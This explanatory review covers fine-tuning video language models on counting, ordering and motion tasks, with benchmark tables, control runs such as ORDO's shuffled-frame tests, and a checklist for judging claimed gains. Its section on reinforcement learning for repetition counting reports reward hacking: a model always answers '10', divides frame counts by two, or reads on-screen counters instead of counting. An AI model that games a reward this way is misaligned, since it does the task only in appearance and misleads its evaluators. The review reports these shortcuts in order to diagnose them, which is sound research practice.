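where s is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the program trains only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many.

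Researchers also decide which parts of the model to train. Kwan and colleagues trained the whole language model of Qwen3-VL-8B but left its vision encoder and connector unchanged. Any gain from such training must come from how the language model uses the same visual tokens.

### Gains on the trained task

#### Badminton

Large gains are easiest to get when the test closely matches the training questions. *FineBadminton* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) annotates 3,215 badminton rallies with details such as the type and quality of each stroke. It uses these annotations to create about 60,000 training questions and a test, FBBench, with 2,413 multiple-choice questions in the same categories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after training, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

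| Category | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 23.5 | 31.5 | 34.4 |
| Strokes and actions | 18.8 | 34.3 | 29.7 |
| Position | 22.3 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| Tactics and quality | 27.2 | 60.4 | 55.5 |
| All | 23.1 | 42.1 | 38.6 |

The trained model beat Gemini overall, but Gemini did better on counting, by only 12 questions out of 413. Changes to the trained model's input also helped it. Both models received frames chosen around the moments when a player hit the shuttlecock, but the trained model also had a module that condensed the frames between hits and emphasised the shuttlecock, players and court.

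He and colleagues separated these effects using another model, VideoLLaMA3-7B. Fine-tuning alone raised its total from 359 to 627 right answers, while its counting score went from 72 to 70. Adding the new frame selection and condensation raised the total to 954 and the counting score to 101. The frame budget may explain why training alone didn't help with counting. An average rally has about ten strokes in 12.4 seconds, so at two frames per second each stroke gets only 2.4 frames.

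Some of the overall gain may come from learning how to answer. VideoLLaMA3 originally scored 14.9 percent, which is worse than random guessing if the questions had six or fewer options. He and colleagues don't describe how they separated training rallies from test rallies, so the trained model may also have had an advantage on familiar footage.

#### Specialised actions

Yadav and colleagues built a much larger training set for VideoNet without human annotators. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find clips of actions in downloaded videos. Gemini was good at finding the clips but not at naming the actions, so the researchers took the names from the videos' titles or speech. In the strictest of three versions, they kept a clip only if the title named an action and Gemini found just one clip in the video. This left 162,000 clips and, at three questions per clip, nearly 500,000 questions.

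Training on this set raised Molmo2-4B from 42.0 to 53.5 percent on the four-option test. The trained model outscored Qwen3-VL-8B, Molmo2-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which scored 44 to 45 percent, but no commercial model, the lowest of which was GPT-5 at 67.6 percent. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 67.4 percent, above Gemini 2.5 Pro (65.8), Gemini 2.5 Flash (65.1) and GPT-4o (66.8) but below GPT-4.1 (69.0) and GPT-5 (71.5). The claim in the abstract of Yadav and colleagues' earlier draft that the trained model surpasses all Gemini models refers to yes-or-no questions and older Gemini models.

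The gain was also uneven. Accuracy rose from 30.3 to 52.0 percent on dance but only from 38.7 to 44.4 percent on sports, and fell from 74.7 to 69.4 percent on food. The researchers searched for training videos using the benchmark's list of actions, so the test measures how well the model recognises new clips of actions it has trained on, not whether it got better at learning unfamiliar ones.

More clips didn't help when the labels were less reliable. Two looser versions of the training set, with 207,000 and 496,000 clips, gave scores of 48.5 and 48.2 percent. All three runs had the same number of training steps, so the model went through the smallest set about twice and didn't finish the largest. The number of passes probably isn't the main reason for the difference in scores, because the model went through the 207,000-clip set about one and a half times and still did hardly better than with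 the largest.

In a test from the earlier draft, the trained model scored 59.7 percent on yes-or-no questions when shown only the middle frame, several points more than the untrained model scored with the whole clip. Seeing the whole clip raised the trained model's score by 7.7 points, the largest such gain of any model compared. Training therefore seems to have improved both its recognition of still pictures and its use of movement.

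#### Descriptions of movement

Training on descriptions can improve a model's descriptions much more than its answers. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *FAVOR-Bench*, a test with 8,184 five-option questions about 1,776 videos, on the order and details of actions and on camera movement. They discarded questions that a text-only model could answer or that GPT-4o could answer from five frames. For training, they collected another 17,152 videos (FAVOR-Train) and had people describe the movements in detail.

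After training on these descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 42.1 percent on the five-option questions, up from 40.8. Most categories changed by about two points or less, but camera movement rose from 33.5 to 39.2 percent. The model improved more, from 48.5 to 56.3 out of 100, when it had to describe a video and a program compared the movements it mentioned with the annotators' list. Tu and colleagues observe that the trained model more often mentions movements such as bending down or turning the head. It may have detected some of these before training without mentioning them.

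On MotionBench, a separate test of movement, the model's score rose from 46.2 to 47.9 percent. This 1.7-point gain is smaller than the 95 percent margin of 2.2 points for the difference between two separately measured scores on about 4,000 questions. The gain on the researchers' own five-option questions is also slightly smaller than its margin of 1.5 points. A paired comparison could show whether either gain is real.

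### More training data

Kwan and colleagues tested whether more data would keep improving counting and ordering. They used a program to generate 500,000 easy-level training videos for the 25 tasks of Video-MME-Logical, and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on subsets of different sizes. The training answers included reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote with access to the program's record of each video. The table shows accuracy in percent by number of training samples, with Gemini 3.1 Pro for comparison.

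| Task | Untrained | 25,000 | 125,000 | 375,000 | 500,000 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, easy | 11.0 | 37.8 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 33.5 | 14.0 |
| Medium | 8.8 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Hard | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Counting, easy | 9.6 | 43.6 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 40.0 | 58.4 |
| Medium | 0.0 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 36.0 |
| Hard | 0.4 | 20.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 30.8 |
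| Ordering, easy | 18.0 | 50.5 | 54.5 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 38.5 |
| Medium | 20.5 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 | 34.0 |
| Hard | 19.5 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 32.5 |
| Spatial, easy | 12.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 87.0 | 35.5 |
| Medium | 14.5 | 59.0 | 66.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 27.5 |
| Hard | 12.5 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 66.0 | 35.5 |
| Structure, easy | 16.5 | 41.5 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 32.0 |
| Medium | 20.0 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 24.5 |
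| Hard | 11.0 | 27.5 | 29.0 | 26.5 | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| Overall | 11.9 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 39.2 | 37.7 | 28.6 |

Kwan and colleagues report a best result of 40 percent at 375,000 samples, with no improvement after that. But the first 25,000 samples account for about 90 percent of the total gain, so the score had nearly levelled off well before 375,000. The small drop at 500,000 could be due to chance.

Accuracy on hard counting rose from 0.4 to 20.4 percent with 25,000 training samples, then fell to 1.6 percent with 125,000. The overall score does not show this drop, and accuracy on easy counting hardly changed. With more training on easy videos, the model may have learned to give only the numbers that are common in them. Comparing the range of its answers before and after the drop would test this. The best fine-tuned model outscores Gemini 3.1 Pro by more than ten points overall, but scores 3.2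 percent on hard counting, compared with Gemini's 30.8 percent.

Ordering carried over to harder videos much better. After training on 375,000 easy samples, the model scored 37.0 percent on hard ordering, almost twice the untrained model's score. The written reasoning in the training samples seems to have been important. When trained on 25,000 samples, the model scored 34.5 percent on hard ordering if the samples included reasoning, but only 6.0 percent if they contained just the answers.

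Part of the early gain probably comes from learning the answer format, which some untrained models got wrong. Training on the same clips and format but with random answers would show how large that part is, but Kwan and colleagues report no such control.

### Making frame order necessary

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, designed training data that a model can't fit without using the order of the frames, and tested the result with control runs. They start from the observation that many questions about movement don't actually require order. Suppose a ball travels between positions 0 and 10, and a model receives five frames:

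| Movement | Positions in order | Positions without their order |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up to the right | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 |
| Slowing down to the right | 0, 4, 7, 9, 10 | 0, 4, 7, 9, 10 |
| Speeding up to the left | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 0, 4, 7, 9, 10 |
| Slowing down to the left | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 |

If the object moved to the right in every training clip, a model could learn that positions bunched on the left mean "speeding up" and get every answer right without knowing which frame came first. When movement to the left and to the right is equally common, each set of positions fits both answers equally often, so the model needs the order of the frames to choose between them.

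Luan and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let M be the frames of a clip without their order, q the question, and c and c′ two possible answers. Training data is order-necessary for the two answers if

P(M | q, c) = P(M | q, c′)

so that any unordered set of frames is equally likely under both. The frames without their order then contain no information about which of the two is right, and no model that ignores order can do better than always choosing the more common one.

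The researchers meet this condition in three ways, one of them exactly:

- **Time reversal.** Playing a clip backwards turns speeding up into slowing down, left into right, and approaching into receding. The program generates both kinds of clip so that each is distributed like the other in reverse, which meets the condition exactly.
- **Matched paths.** Constant speed has no opposite, so its clips cover the same path between the same endpoints as the others. The spacing of the positions still differs, which leaves a small clue.
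- **Even coverage for counting.** A ball moves back and forth 1 to 12 times over the same stretch in about 30 seconds. The length of the clip doesn't depend on the count, and the positions are spread almost evenly whatever the count is.

They generated 4,000 clips for six tasks: changes of speed, direction, movement out and back, counting back-and-forth movements, which of two objects starts first, and how many objects are moving. They then trained low-rank adapters in the language model and left the vision encoder and connector unchanged. To keep the model from getting worse on ordinary footage, they also showed it 2,140 real videos and penalised it for departing from its original answers. A run on a 9-billion-parameter model took 3.8 hours on two consumer graphics cards.

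#### The gain and the controls

The main control repeats the training with the frames of each clip in random order. The model still gets the same pictures, questions, answers and practice with the format, but it can't learn to tell a clip from its reverse. The researchers then test it on videos with the frames in normal order. The table shows average accuracy before training on four tests of movement and order (TOMATO, TVBench, MotionBench and TempCompass), and the change, in points, after training.

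| Model | Before | ORDO | Shuffled frames | ORDO, without TOMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.6 | +7.6 | +0.8 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.6 | +4.9 | −0.8 | +2.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 56.5 | +5.1 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54.6 | +7.0 | +0.6 | +2.8 |

Most of the average gain comes from TOMATO, where scores rose by 14 to 22 points. Part of that gain doesn't require frames in the right order, since training a control on shuffled frames raised Qwen3.5-9B's TOMATO score by 4.3 points. On TOMATO's speed questions, the untrained model answered "accelerating" or "decelerating" only 9 percent of the time. Both trained versions did so about two thirds of the time, but the control was right in 55 percent of those cases and the ORDO version in 96 percent. Both had learned which answers were likely, but only the ORDO version could tell acceleration from deceleration.

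In another control, the researchers kept the frames in order but replaced the answers with random ones. Qwen3.5-9B's average fell by 5.3 points, so exposure to the clips doesn't explain the gain either.

Tests that change the frame order also suggest that the model learned to use it. Shuffling TOMATO's frames lowered the trained Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 54.6 to 25.6 percent, close to the untrained model's 23.3 percent on shuffled frames. When the researchers played the clips backwards, the trained model chose the reversed answer 54.5 percent of the time, up from 19.9 percent before training.

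#### What carries over

Luan and colleagues chose their six tasks with the four movement tests in mind, so gains on other tests are stronger evidence than gains on those four. They kept two tests out of all design decisions. On TimeBlind, which gives credit only when a model answers all four linked questions correctly, fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 25.0 to 42.7 percent. On Vinoground, which pairs videos whose captions use the same words in a different order, its score rose from 76.2 to 83.9 percent. Changes on MVBench, a broader test, ranged from a loss of 1.4 points for Molmo2-8B to a gain of 2.6 points for Qwen3.5-4B.

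Counting did not carry over to MotionBench. Although 16 percent of the training clips were about counting back-and-forth movements, accuracy on the benchmark's repetition questions fell by 8.7, 7.3 and 4.4 points for the three larger models. The shuffled-frame control also lost 7.8 points, so learning to use frame order isn't the cause. The training may have taught answer habits that suit counting one to twelve movements of a ball but not counting repetitions in real footage.

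Training on data with shortcuts still worked fairly well. In this version of the data, the length of a clip revealed, for example, whether the ball sped up or slowed down, but some tasks still required order. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's average by 5.7 points, compared with 7.6 for the version without shortcuts, and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 4.4, compared with 4.9. Training on questions that didn't require order at all changed the two averages by +1.9 and −1.4 points, respectively. Training on questions with order-dependent answers clearly matters, but the benefit of removing every shortcut is modest, at least for Qwen3-VL-8B.

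#### New information or better use of it

RepProbe found counts in models' activations that their answers didn't reflect, and Luan and colleagues found something similar for speed. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe on Qwen3.5-9B's middle layers could tell accelerating from decelerating clips 84 percent of the time, but the model chose correctly only 52 percent of the time. After fine-tuning, it chose correctly 90 percent of the time, so the training seems to have helped this model use information it already had.

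In Molmo2-8B, by contrast, no probe exceeded 66 percent before training, but one reached 89 percent afterwards, so the model apparently learned to compute something new. These results come from only 164 clips. Removing the directions that a probe had found hardly affected the model's choices, so the probes show where the information is available but not how the model uses it.

### Reinforcement learning

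Supervised fine-tuning makes given answers more likely, while reinforcement learning works with answers that the model produces itself. Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-VL-4B in thinking mode to count exercise repetitions. The model answered each question four times, and a program scored every answer:

reward = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y)

Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If a clip has 20 repetitions and the model answers 10, 10, 12 and 18, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.625, so only "18" becomes more likely. If the program rewarded only exact answers, all four would get zero and the model would learn nothing from the clip.

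The final run used 391 clips and raised exact match on PushupBench from 8.2 to 14.5 percent. Mean absolute error fell from 8.9 to 5.7, and R-squared rose from −0.34 to 0.38. The trained model does better than always answering "10", which scores 9.9 percent, but is far behind Gemini 3 Flash, which scores 42.1 percent.

An earlier run on 968 clips produced a worse model, with 5.9 percent exact match and an R-squared of 0.23. Its exact match was lower than before training, but its R-squared was much higher, so the model's answers had begun to follow the true counts. More than half of the 968 clips came from a collection whose movements were often too fast to capture at five frames per second. Removing that collection, and all clips with exactly ten repetitions, left the 391 clips.

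#### Rewards for not counting

The researchers found three ways the model earned rewards without counting. One was always answering "10", the most common count in the original training set. This earned an average reward of 0.65 out of 1. One version of the model gave that answer 99 percent of the time and scored 11 percent on exact match, which would have looked like an improvement on 8.2 percent.

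In early experiments, the researchers gave the model exactly two frames per repetition, so it learned to divide the frame count by two. Its rewards rose steadily during training, but its score on PushupBench didn't improve. The researchers solved this by sampling every clip at the same rate.

The model also read counters and timers on the screen. Of 23,040 answers from an early run, 3.4 percent mentioned such text. The share rose from 1.3 percent for clips with one to five repetitions to 29.4 percent for clips with more than 50. Above ten repetitions, the model was almost never right when its answer didn't mention on-screen text. For clips with 31 to 50 repetitions, it was right 15.4 percent of the time when it mentioned the text and 0.4 percent when it didn't, so training on these clips mainly rewarded reading the screen. The researchers removed 105 videos with such text from their pool.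 They found these cases by searching the model's written reasoning, so they would have missed any where the model read a counter without mentioning it.

#### Gains on other tests

After training on the 391 clips, the model scored 2.75 points higher on TVBench, 2.45 on MVBench, 1.23 on PerceptionTest and 0.5 on MotionBench. Within TVBench, it gained 35.3 points on direction of movement and 7.7 on counting actions but lost 17.6 on counting objects. Li and colleagues conclude that learning to count repetitions improves reasoning about time in general.

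The pattern fits that explanation, but it is weak evidence without a control run. The researchers highlight the subtasks that improved most, and large changes on small subtasks are partly luck. The model may also have learned to finish its reasoning or format its answers more reliably. Training on the same clips with shuffled frames would show how much of the gain depends on movement. Luan and colleagues cite a controlled study in which Sadhu and Cooper found that much of the gain from reinforcement learning on synthetic clips doesn't depend on the frames. The drop in object counting performance also suggests that the model didn't learn to count in general.

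#### Tasks made automatically

Another approach, VideoSSR, uses reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can make from ordinary videos, such as putting shuffled clips back in order. The original order is the correct answer, so nobody has to annotate the videos.

Luan and colleagues tested a similar task, in which the model had to identify the order of three segments. They used supervised fine-tuning and their own generated clips, so this was not a test of VideoSSR itself. Training on this task raised the average on the four movement tests by 3.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 2.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B, less than ORDO did. Ordering segments requires a model to use time but gives it little practice at judging speed. Training on a simpler task, deciding whether real footage was running forwards or backwards, added only 0.1 and 0.2 points, and the models never did better than chance at it.

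### Judging a claimed gain

These questions help to establish what a higher score after fine-tuning means:

- **Did the input change too?** The model should receive the same frames and prompt before and after training. If the researchers also changed how they select frames, they should report the effect of each change separately.
- **Could the untrained model answer in the right format?** A starting score below chance suggests that it couldn't. Coverage before and after training shows how much of the gain comes from usable answers.
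- **Does the model beat a constant answer?** For counting, this requires R-squared or a plot of predicted against true counts as well as exact match.
- **Did the ability in question improve?** A higher total can hide a loss in counting or ordering. Results should also cover longer videos and larger counts than those in training.
- **Is the gain larger than the margin of error?** The margin should come from a paired comparison, and repeated training runs should give similar results.
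- **Does the gain appear on independent tests?** The best evidence comes from new footage and from tests that the researchers did not use when designing the training. Selection tests should have distractors as similar as those in LLaVAction.
- **What happens when training uses shuffled frames or random answers?** If shuffled frames produce the same gain, the model didn't learn it from the order of events. If random answers do, it didn't learn it from the right answers.
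- **Does the trained model respond to changes in the video?** Reversing a clip should reverse an answer about order, and cutting six lunges from a clip should lower the count by six.
- **What got worse?** A model that gains on direction but loses on counting may be a good choice for one use and a bad one for another.
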